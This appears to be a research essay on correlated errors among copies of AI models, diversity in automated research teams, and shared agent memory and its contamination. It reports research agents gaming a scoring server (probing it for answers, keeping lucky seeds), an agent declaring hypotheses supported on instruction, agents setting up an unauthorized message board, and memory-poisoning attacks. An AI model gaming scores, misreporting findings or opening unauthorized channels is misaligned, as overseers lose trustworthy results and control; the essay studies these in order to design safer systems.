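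A panel can be useful even when its effective number of independent votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labeling products for online shops, reports that its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but the panel beat every judge in it. Correlations between judges averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

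*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest correlation between models from different companies. Three models estimated the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. All three tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Some of the correlation also comes from the unpredictability of the events rather than from shared blind spots. If two forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are off by 0.7, even if 70% was the best possible estimate.

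Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied many more models, over 350 in all, and used a different measure, which was how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. A wrong answer can be plausible enough that models with nothing in common choose it, so agreement above chance does not by itself prove that models share a flaw.

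Kim and colleagues also found that agreement was higher between models from the same company, and higher between accurate models even when they came from different companies. The link with accuracy matters because laboratories will want their most accurate models to do AI research. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be ones that other good models also make.

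Laboratories could try to choose models that fail on different questions. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) present a way to do this without first testing the models on questions with known answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and ran them through a file compressor. If two responses are built in a similar way, they compress better together than separately. Tieman and Markou subtracted the part of this effect that came from the responses' length and choice of characters, leaving the part that came from the order of the text.

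Pairs of models with less similar responses by this measure were less likely to share wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, although the relationship was modest (average correlation −0.22). When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen to be as different as possible gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups chosen without regard to diversity. Tieman and Markou attribute the small gain partly to how little the models available to choose from differed.

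### Where the shared errors come from

Copies of one model share errors because the same weights process every question. Spiro proposes three possible causes of shared errors between models from different companies: overlapping training data, similar preference training and similar architecture. Spiro does not test these causes, but other studies provide some evidence on each.

Overlapping training data is the simplest explanation. All the major developers train on large parts of the public internet, so a mistake that is common online reaches every model. Spiro found a hint of this in human forecasts made before the release of ChatGPT. The forecasters were too confident that events would happen in largely the same subject areas where the models later showed that bias. The correlation was 0.87, but it covers only five subject areas. If the correlation is real, the models learned the bias from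 human writing.

Preference training is the cause of shared errors with the strongest experimental support. After a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, developers usually train it further on pairs of responses, so that it becomes more likely to give the response that people or another model preferred and less likely to give the other. Begin and colleagues compared the open model Tulu 3 just before and just after this step. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-weight version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-weight version. The step concentrates a model's responses on the kind that raters like, so copies that might have given different answers now give the same one.

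Preference training also makes the model more accurate, which is why developers use it. In the larger version of Tulu 3, the error rate fell from 32% to 22%. But the gain for a pair of copies is much smaller. If two copies answer every question, the formula for joint errors implies that both would be wrong on about 20% of questions before preference training and about 18% after it. When one copy is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too rises from 64% to 80%, so the second copy becomes a worse check on the first.

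More randomness in the choice of each word reduces the correlation, because some copies then stray from the common answer. When Begin and colleagues raised the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between Llama copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%. A panel can easily outvote random errors, but it gains little from adding them to judges who would otherwise have been right.

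When the nine judge models in Kohli's test reasoned step by step before answering, their error correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell slightly. Kohli suggests that the models reason in similar ways and so make similar mistakes.

The role of architecture is hardest to isolate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. But such models often descend from the same original model, so they also share training data and some of their weights. Nearly all leading language models also use variants of the transformer, so researchers have few other designs to compare.

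Knowing which companies made two models doesn't reliably show whether any of these causes affects both. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than two from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A laboratory that uses another company's model as a reviewer gets some independence, but it has to measure how much.

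### Anthropic's nine automated researchers

The studies above used short questions with known answers. Research agents also have to decide what to try, and sharing identical weights can narrow their choices too. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Claude agents far outscored two human researchers in the experiment, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in detail in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

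Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, a store for exchanging code and access to a server that scored its submissions. The agents had to train a model with 4 billion weights to judge which of two chatbot responses was better. They could use only the labels of a much weaker model with half a billion weights, which were often wrong. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

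(accuracy of the trained model − accuracy of the weak model) ÷ (accuracy of the strong model trained on correct labels − accuracy of the weak model).

On this scale, the two researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four published methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

Wen and colleagues started each of the agents that scored 0.97 with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that inspect a model's internal activity or changing how much weight each training example gets. They also ran a team of nine agents without assigned directions. To compare the variety of the two teams' ideas, they had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, then calculated the entropy of the mix. Entropy is 0 if all nine agents are working on the same family and about 3.2 bits if each is working on a different one.

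The agents in the team without directions quickly converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with directions kept its variety, improved faster and finished with a higher score. Lack of variety slowed the team without directions, but according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that team still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

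The agents could read each other's posts, so imitation may have caused some of the collapse. But Wen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they had Claude write a large pool of research ideas before any work began. Self-training was also heavily overrepresented in that pool, and further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the imbalance without removing it. The bias toward certain ideas evidently comes from the weights, so agents would probably converge on those ideas even if they never communicated.

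Other agents have behaved the same way. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports more than 20 runs on continual learning, in which a model has to learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. Every run produced a variation of the same method, which trains a small add-on to the model and penalizes changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The agents gave their methods different names, such as SACL, CoSiLoRA and ELoRA, which made them look more varied than they were.

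But convergence does not always hurt results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten faults in small models. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95% used preference training. Chen and colleagues attribute these choices to the dominant published research on each subject.

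The teams that explored more widely did not score higher, and giving the five agents different directions written by human researchers did not help. On two faults, the agents switched their main method partway through when an alternative worked better. On average, a team reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its run.

The two experiments differ in their models, problems and kinds of direction, so the value of giving copies different directions probably depends on the problem. Copies lose little by agreeing on a method if the literature already points to a good one, but if the obvious method does not work, they may all spend their time on it. A laboratory cannot always tell in advance which is the case.

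The April agents also looked for ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the weak supervisor.
- On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or guessed which model had written each program and how reliable that model was.
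- Some agents trained with many random starting values, kept the luckiest result and trained the next model from it.
- Agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was extremely strict. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the test. Adding copies offers little protection against such tricks, since all the copies work toward the same score and can benefit from the same loophole.

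The legitimate methods had a related weakness, in that they worked less reliably outside the original experiment. Anthropic tried the two best methods on new subjects, allowing only their settings to change. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics, but on coding it made the strong model worse than its weak supervisor. One of the leading methods had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the result by only half a percentage point, which was within the noise.

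Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the production model's own judgments too crudely, and they tested only one method at that scale. But they also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models on which the agents developed them. All nine agents had worked with the same data and the same pair of models, so only a test on something new, not agreement among the agents, could have revealed this problem.

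### When every copy acts alike

Many copies doing the same thing can cause harm, even if the choice would be reasonable for one of them. In its August 2026 study of large groups of agents, Anthropic calls individual agents "low variance", meaning that agents with the same model, software and context tend to take very similar actions even when they have a huge range of options.

Some of the examples are harmless. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was asked to build something impressive, more than half chose a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw images, or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to each other, but those with similar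 projects still ran into similar failures.

A shared system can break down when every agent makes the same choice. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. A single agent might have gained from such a program, but all of them used one and flooded the queue. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

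Agents in an automated laboratory would share many resources, including chips, storage and human reviewers' time. People who compete for a resource usually vary in how early they notice a shortage and how aggressively they respond, which spreads out the demand. Identical agents may all respond at once. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. That expectation applies less to a laboratory that starts thousands of copies of one model with nearly the same instructions. The agents might prevent a flood of requests by agreeing on rules in a common forum, but Anthropic says this would depend on their instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate.

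### Whether models could be more diverse than people

AI teams today think in much less varied ways than human teams, which Trammell calls "a severe limitation". Trammell suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. But Trammell thinks the limitation is temporary, because developers can alter an artificial neural network much more easily than anyone can alter a brain. With enough investment in further training, developers should eventually be able to build AI teams that think in more varied ways than human teams of the same size.

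Some agents already match people in the variety of their methods. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole analysis 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs. Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. Claude Code's models varied about as much as the human teams' did. Most of the agents' estimates fell in the same range as the human ones.

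Codex's models were much more alike than the human teams' models. Both agents used a narrower range of countries than people did. A similar share of the agents' and people's models had an exact duplicate in the same group, but the agents' largest clusters had 17 or 18 identical models, while the largest human cluster had 3. The two agents also resembled each other more than either resembled the people, even though different companies had built the agents.

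Varied methods did not guarantee independent conclusions either. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test with an instruction to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5. A badly worded instruction sent to every copy could therefore bias nearly all their conclusions in the same direction, even while their analyses still looked diverse.

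*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) supports Trammell's claim that developers can train for variety, at least in the ideas a model proposes. It describes training a model with 8 billion weights to propose more original research. After training, the model's proposals were spread more evenly across seven approaches to research, the equivalent of using about 6.6 approaches equally, up from about 5.2. Part of the gain came from exposing the model to unfamiliar actions early in training.

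Getting copies to propose different ideas is easier than getting them to judge independently. An agent prompted to propose an unusual experiment can still misread the result in the same way as every other copy. Begin and colleagues tested this more directly by giving ten Llama copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert. The error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without any loss of accuracy, and the ten copies became worth about 2.1 independent forecasters, up from 1.6. The change took little effort and helped nearly as much as mixing two model families, but it left the group far below Kohli's estimate for people.

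Kohli calculates that halving the correlation between the nine judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would make them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Developers would have to build models that make different mistakes, but they have commercial reasons to build similar ones. They train on the same public data because it is useful, apply preference training because it improves the product, and would rather run many copies of their best model than a mixture that includes worse ones. Trammell may be right that AI teams could become more diverse than human ones, but someone would have to pay for that diversity, and it would not improve a score that measures only individual accuracy.

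## What shared memory adds, and how much sharing is too much

Copies that work separately may each have to make the same discovery. A shared memory avoids this repeated work, but it can also lead them all toward the same idea, so a laboratory has to decide how much its copies should share.

### Where an agent's knowledge sits

An agent can draw on its weights, its context and any store it can search. Changing the weights takes more training, and nobody can reliably correct a single fact by editing them directly. The context changes with every step, but it belongs to one instance and disappears when the session ends.

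A shared memory store outlasts the session, and people can read, correct or delete its entries. But an entry affects an agent only once it is in that agent's context. Context is limited, so a search usually picks out a handful of entries for the agent to see, and findings that the search misses don't affect the agent.

| Store | What an entry holds | How later agents use it |
|---|---|---|
| Result log | A change, the test conditions and the score | They skip what failed and start from the best result |
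| Forum or paper archive | An argument or a report in prose | They look for ideas and explanations, and reply to or cite the entry |
| Code store | Programs, data and trained models | They run or modify the files |
| Skill library | A procedure for one kind of task, as instructions or a script | They follow it when they meet such a task |
| Archive of program variants | Complete versions of an agent's own software, with their scores | They branch off from any earlier version |

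Many systems combine several kinds of shared memory. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), each research agent ends a session by filing a report and its code in an archive, and the report can cite earlier ones. *OpenKAGE* (2026) gives a group of agents a shared knowledge graph and skill library, and includes an experiment that moves both into a newly started group, which is possible only because they are stored outside the individual agents.

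### From separate attempts to cumulative progress

Suppose an agent finds that training crashes when it doubles the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each update), and that a slower start to training prevents the crash. The agent records the change, the result and the settings in the shared memory. A week later, another agent plans a similar change and finds the entry. This agent is training a larger model, so it tests whether the slower start works there too. If it does, the agent writes a script that adjusts the start automatically. Later agents run the script without learning about the crash, and spend their time on the next problem.

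Sharing matters because improvements can build on each other. If ten agents each find a different 2% improvement and never share them, each agent is only 2% better than before. If they share all ten and the improvements combine perfectly, every agent is about 22% better (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). Real improvements often overlap or conflict, so the true gain would be smaller, but agents that don't share cannot gain anything from combining them.

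*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) builds such a cycle for agents that use websites and fix software. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded and extracts several lessons from the record. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. Before the next task, a search finds the most similar past tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. The memory starts empty, and the agent's weights never change.

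| Test | Model | Success without memory | Success with ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| WebArena | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 38.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 57.4% |

These gains are modest, and the models are now more than a year old, but the gains required no training. Agents with the memory also usually needed fewer steps.

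Part of the gain came from recording failures. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from failures too. The form of the record matters. Another memory system, which stores successful routines, fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when Ouyang and colleagues added failures to it, because a failed routine is not much use as a template. A lesson can explain what to avoid. The model that judged whether attempts succeeded was right only 72.7% of the time, but results were similar with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate.

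*MetaShare* (2026) describes a stricter record for agents that rewrite their own software. Each entry lists the mechanism an agent tried (such as retrying after a badly formatted reply), where the change came from, and its measured effect, positive or negative. The system writes an entry only after a test, so agents cannot record an effect they merely expect. Agents search successes and failures separately, so a long list of successes does not crowd out the failures.

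Memory also makes parallel attempts more productive. Without memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on shopping tasks rose from 39.0% to 42.2% when it made five attempts at each task and the system chose the best. With ReasoningBank and lessons drawn from comparing the five attempts, it rose from 49.7% to 55.1%. Even a randomly chosen attempt succeeded 53.0% of the time, because the comparisons had improved the lessons available for later tasks.

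### Archives of self-improving agents

An archive of program variants preserves whole designs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one simple coding agent and let it rewrite its own software, but kept the language model inside it unchanged. In each round, the system picks a version from the archive. That version studies the logs of its past tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system tests the copy and archives it if it can still edit code, even when it scores worse than its parent. High-scoring versions with few descendants are the most likely to be picked, but any version can be.

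After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks tested, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A version of the system that kept only the latest working agent did worse on both, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two changes that had lowered the score, so a system that always built on the current best agent would have abandoned that line.

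The improvements included finer tools for editing files, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose between them. They also helped models that had not been used in the search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original software and 59.5% with the improved version. A laboratory could therefore carry such gains to its next model without retraining. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the idea by letting agents rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements, part of which was set by hand in the earlier system.

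In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent inherits only from its own ancestors, so a discovery on one branch never reaches the others. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that selects two parent agents at a time, pools their code changes, failed tasks and test logs, and lets each parent use all of this material to write an improved version of itself. This system solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for a system with isolated branches. On Polyglot, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%. Both systems created the same number of agents with the same schedule of models, so this is a fairly direct test of what sharing adds.

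To protect variety, Weng and colleagues also ranked potential parents by performance multiplied by the square root of novelty. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets its closest rivals solve, so an agent that solves unusual tasks can become a parent despite a lower overall score. The experiment shows that some sharing is better than none, but only two parents shared at a time, so it does not show that a thousand agents should all read the same material.

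### How gains grow with the number of contributors

*Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) reports that ten agents with a common memory reached a success rate of 62% after 50 questions each, about what one agent achieved after 500. The ten gathered experience ten times as fast as one, which corresponds to a λ of 1 in the growth model, meaning no penalty for working in parallel. But all ten worked through the same 50 questions in different orders, so the memory soon held successful solutions to questions that other agents had yet to reach, and exact repeats like these are less common in research.

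In *XferAgent* (2026), agents built on two different software frameworks pooled their experience of GAIA, a test of general assistants. Average accuracy was 40.4% with two agents, 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight. Each agent brought lessons from another 20 questions, so the total experience quadrupled along with the number of agents. A single agent that had studied all those questions might have done as well, but shared memory would still save time, since eight agents can study them at once.

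In a task closer to research, *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) gave teams of agents a private server for research papers and asked them to find better ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. Before each project, a team read five earlier papers by agents and five from the human literature. Over 40 papers, the best accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%. When three teams worked in parallel and shared their papers, progress was faster and the best accuracy reached about 79.8%, though at a higher computing cost.

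Choosing the best of 40 methods by its score on the same 500 questions makes the gain look larger than it is. The winning method also helped on other tests and with other models, but by only 3.3% on average. At least part of the accumulated knowledge was general, and the rest may have been specific to MATH-500.

### Why well-connected groups can settle too early

If every copy can see the best result so far, most will probably try to improve on it. That is efficient if the result is close to the best possible, but if it is a dead end, few copies will be looking elsewhere.

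In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups of agents searching for the best solution to a complex task. The task had many local peaks, solutions that no small change could improve. Each agent copied a neighbor's solution if it was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change. When all the agents could see each other, they did better early on but soon gathered on one peak, often a mediocre one. When each could see only a few others, good solutions spread more slowly and agents explored different areas, so the group did worse at first but better in the end.

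Experiments with people suggest that the effect of sharing depends on what the group shares. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) had people solve a complex problem in 16-person networks. Members of tightly clustered networks found more varied information but proposed less varied theories. This suggests that AI agents should share data freely but hold back their conclusions, at least for a while.

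How often a group shares its answers also matters. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which some groups could see each other's answers throughout, while others saw them only every third round. Constant contact raised the average, because everyone could copy a good answer, but people explored less and found the best answers less often. Groups with occasional contact had a high average and also found the best answers more often, because their members explored alone for two rounds and then copied whatever had worked. A laboratory could do the same by opening its shared memory to agents at intervals.

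### Zollman's argument for communicating less

Lazer and Friedman's agents could see at once how good a solution was. In research, a test can mislead, which is another reason to limit sharing. The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrated this in his 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* with four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one they already understand well.

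The researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both trials go slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment was better and a 60% chance if it was worse, so each multiplies the odds in the treatment's favor by two thirds. If everyone sees both results, even the most optimistic researcher drops from 66% to 46%. All four then use the old treatment, and because using it reveals nothing about the new one, they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

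If the most optimistic researcher had seen only one of the two results, they would still have put the probability at about 56% and run another trial, so less communication would have kept the better treatment in testing.

In computer simulations of researchers choosing between treatments, Zollman compared groups whose members all saw each other's results with rings in which each member saw only two neighbors' results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often but took much longer. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six researchers. Networks with fewer links were generally more reliable, because unlucky results reached fewer researchers, but slower, because good results also reached fewer researchers.

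*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that this advantage is fragile. Zollman's treatments had success rates of 50% and 50.1%, which are very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank as groups grew. At Zollman's success rates, a fully connected group of 100 found the better treatment 99.12% of the time, compared with 100% for the ring. The fully connected group needed an average of 20 rounds, while the ring needed 1,977.

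Communicating less therefore helps only when the group is small, each round brings little data and the rival theories perform almost equally well. AI research often meets the last two conditions, since agents may test each change to a training method only once and many changes make only a small difference. But an automated laboratory would not be a small group, and few laboratories would accept work that took a hundred times as long to gain less than one percentage point of reliability.

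The simulations also assume that the errors in different researchers' results are independent. Sharing less protects against unlucky or careless results, which differ from copy to copy, but not against a blind spot that all the copies have.

Rosenstock and colleagues recommend other remedies that let everyone see all the data. Some researchers can keep testing the less popular theory, or the group can demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. Zollman notes that human scientists may need special rewards to work on a theory they expect to fail. But a laboratory can simply assign some of its AI copies to such a theory.

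These remedies have the same purpose as a sparse network. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many methods for improving group decisions, from stubborn members to noisy communication, work by keeping several solutions under consideration for a time. The diversity has to be temporary, and *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the same methods can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. Copies that start with similar ideas would need stronger measures than a human group to stay diverse.

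### AREAL-RSI: sharing with conditions

*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) turned several of these ideas into a working system. A leader agent directs a fixed team of researcher agents, each of which works on the whole task. At the start, the leader gives each researcher a profile with an orientation (the kinds of hypotheses to pursue), background knowledge and a set of skills. The researchers then work in parallel, and the leader decides which findings to pass on and to whom.

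A shared finding has five parts:

- the result that the researcher observed
- an interpretation of the result
- the conditions of the test, such as the inputs and the standard for success
- the remaining uncertainty
- references to the reports, files or logs that support it

The system also records which researcher first reported the finding. Keeping the result separate from its interpretation lets another researcher accept the measurement but doubt the explanation. Suppose a change makes a program run faster but also makes it give wrong answers on some inputs, perhaps because it skips a step. Other researchers would abandon the change if they read only that it failed, or copy the fault if they read only that it saved time. With a full entry, they can restore the missing step and test whether the program is still faster.

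The leader labels each finding as a problem, meaning an unsolved failure or risk, or a positive result that others can use. It may send a problem to at most one researcher besides the one who reported it, because sending it to everyone could lead the whole team to the same uncertain diagnosis. It may send a positive result to any researcher who could benefit. It must cite at least one new piece of evidence to change a label from problem to positive.

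These rules leave gaps. The limit applies only to messages the leader sends, so researchers can still look up public records of a problem. The system checks that new evidence exists, but not whether it supports the solution. The instructions tell researchers to test a finding against their own conditions before they adopt it, but nothing forces them to.

Zhou and colleagues compared three arrangements of four agents on KernelBench, where the task is to write faster versions of kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. In the first arrangement, the agents worked independently. In the second, they shared experience, and in the third, they shared experience and had specialized roles. The table gives the final program's running time in milliseconds, so lower is better.

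| Model and task | Independent | Sharing alone | Sharing with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, L1P63 | 5.200 | 4.731 | 4.665 |
| GPT-6 Astra, L2P71 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.251 |
| GPT-6 Astra, L3P10 | 8.815 | 7.379 | 6.395 |
| GPT-6 Astra, L3P19 | 0.482 | 0.479 | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, L1P63 | 11.944 | 15.633 | 10.498 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, L2P71 | 0.523 | 0.593 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, L3P19 | 1.766 | 1.579 | 1.407 |

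On the remaining task, L3P10 with Luna, no arrangement produced a correct program.

Sharing alone helped Astra on all four tasks, but it made Luna's programs 31% slower on one task and 13% slower on another. Luna, the weaker model, may be worse at judging whether another agent's finding applies to its own program, though two tasks are too few to establish that. Sharing with roles produced the fastest program every time, 1.9% to 27.5% faster than the one from independent work.

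Each figure comes from a single run, so any one difference could be luck. The overall pattern is less likely to be luck. If the three arrangements were equally good, one named in advance would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of coming first in all seven comparisons. The evidence for sharing alone is weaker. It beat independent work in five of the seven comparisons, but if the two were equally good, sharing would still do at least that well more than a fifth of the time.

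The experiment did not include agents that had roles but did not share, so the roles may account for much of the gain. It also did not isolate the effect of the limit on circulating problems. The result fits the theory that sharing works best when something else keeps the agents different, but comparing all four combinations of roles and sharing would be a much better test.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the full AREAL-RSI system with a version of OpenAI's Codex agent that pursues a set goal. AREAL-RSI did better on all six measures with both models. With Astra, for example, it made the kernels an average of 8.59 times as fast as the reference programs, compared with 6.28 times for Codex. But in the kernel and AI research tests, each AREAL-RSI researcher had as much working time as the whole Codex system, so part of the team's advantage comes from using more computing.

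After each project, the leader reviews the records and may revise the researchers' orientations, knowledge and skills for later projects. The system checks that each revision cites evidence from the project and has the right structure, but no one has to show that it improves future work. Zhou and colleagues have not measured whether the revisions do, so the "recursive" part of the system, in which one project makes the next more productive, remains untested.

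The revisions change procedures and leave the model's weights unchanged. People can read every revised instruction or script and restore an older version if a new one turns out harmful. That would be much harder if a laboratory trained its next model on the accumulated memory.

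## How false entries persist in shared memory

Contamination is false, outdated or planted content in a shared memory that later work relies on. People can correct it only once they know which entries are wrong. Until then, agents treat a false entry like any other and build on it.

### How false entries get in

A false entry can begin as an honest mistake. Suppose an agent tests a new training schedule once, gets a lucky starting value, and records a 2% improvement. Every agent that later adopts the schedule relies on a gain that doesn't exist.

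Agents are prone to such mistakes when they have to judge their own work. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed by hand the lessons that agents running on Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.6 Sol drew from failed attempts at household, shopping and tool-use tasks. Depending on the model and task, the agents praised an action that had contributed to the failure in 20% to 44% of memory updates, and blamed the wrong cause in 25% to 53%. The agents could not learn from successes and got no feedback on what had gone wrong, so a laboratory with good tests should see lower error rates.

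A true result can also mislead if the entry omits the conditions it depends on. An agent may find that a slow start prevents crashes in large-batch training, then record only that training should start slowly. Agents using small batches would waste compute by following this advice. Between 20% and 35% of the updates that Zhao and colleagues reviewed dropped conditions or added unjustified certainty. In one case, advice to go back before starting a new search became a rule to go back from every results page.

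Attackers can exploit the same weakness. *SkillPoison* (2026) and *OEP* (2026) describe attacks in which the stored experiences are correct, but agents draw lessons from them that fail elsewhere. A filter that checks only for false statements would miss these attacks.

Other entries are correct at first but become outdated. If an agent records how much memory a cluster has and the laboratory then installs chips with more memory, later agents may keep limiting their experiments unnecessarily. Often nobody records that the old entry is wrong. The benchmark *STALE* (2026) tests for this problem, in which a later observation invalidates a memory without explicitly contradicting it. In the cluster example, an agent might have to infer the change from the log of a job that used more memory than the old entry lists.

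An outsider without access to the memory can plant a false entry by placing misleading material where an agent will read and record it. Someone with access could write in another agent's name. The newsletter Turing Post reports that the OpenAI agents that set up an unauthorized message board discussed how to authenticate messages, because senders could use false names.

### Why later agents cannot question the author

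An agent that doubts a claim in a conversation can ask the agent that made it which settings it used and whether it repeated the test. This is usually impossible with a memory entry, because the instance that wrote it has stopped running and its context is gone. A laboratory can start another copy of the model, but the new copy knows no more about the test than the surviving records contain, and it might give a plausible but wrong answer. Readers of a scientific paper, by contrast, can usually write to its authors, who may remember details they left out.

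Agents readily accept an entry that nothing contradicts. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of six agents write claims to a common store over six rounds. Another instance of the same model, the reader, then answered questions using only that store. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 5. When the store held one false claim on the subject and no true one, the reader repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Its only alternative was to decline to answer, which it did whenever the store was empty.

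### How one false entry gets 120 descendants

Agents base new entries partly on old ones. If each entry informs three new ones in the next round and the error passes to all of them, a false entry has 3 descendants after one round, 12 after two, 39 after three and 120 after four (3 + 9 + 27 + 81). Deleting the original after the fourth round leaves all 120 in place.

Real errors will not pass to every entry that draws on them. If each false entry leads to an average of R new false ones, the expected number of false descendants after n rounds is

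R + R² + … + Rⁿ.

The errors multiply if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1, in which case their expected total never exceeds R/(1 − R). Agents can lower R by checking entries before they use them. The table assumes that each entry would inform three others without checks, and that every check has the same independent chance of catching the error.

| Chance that a check catches the error | R | False descendants after four rounds | After eight rounds |
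|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 3 | 120 | 9,840 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 12 | 74 |
| 67% | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

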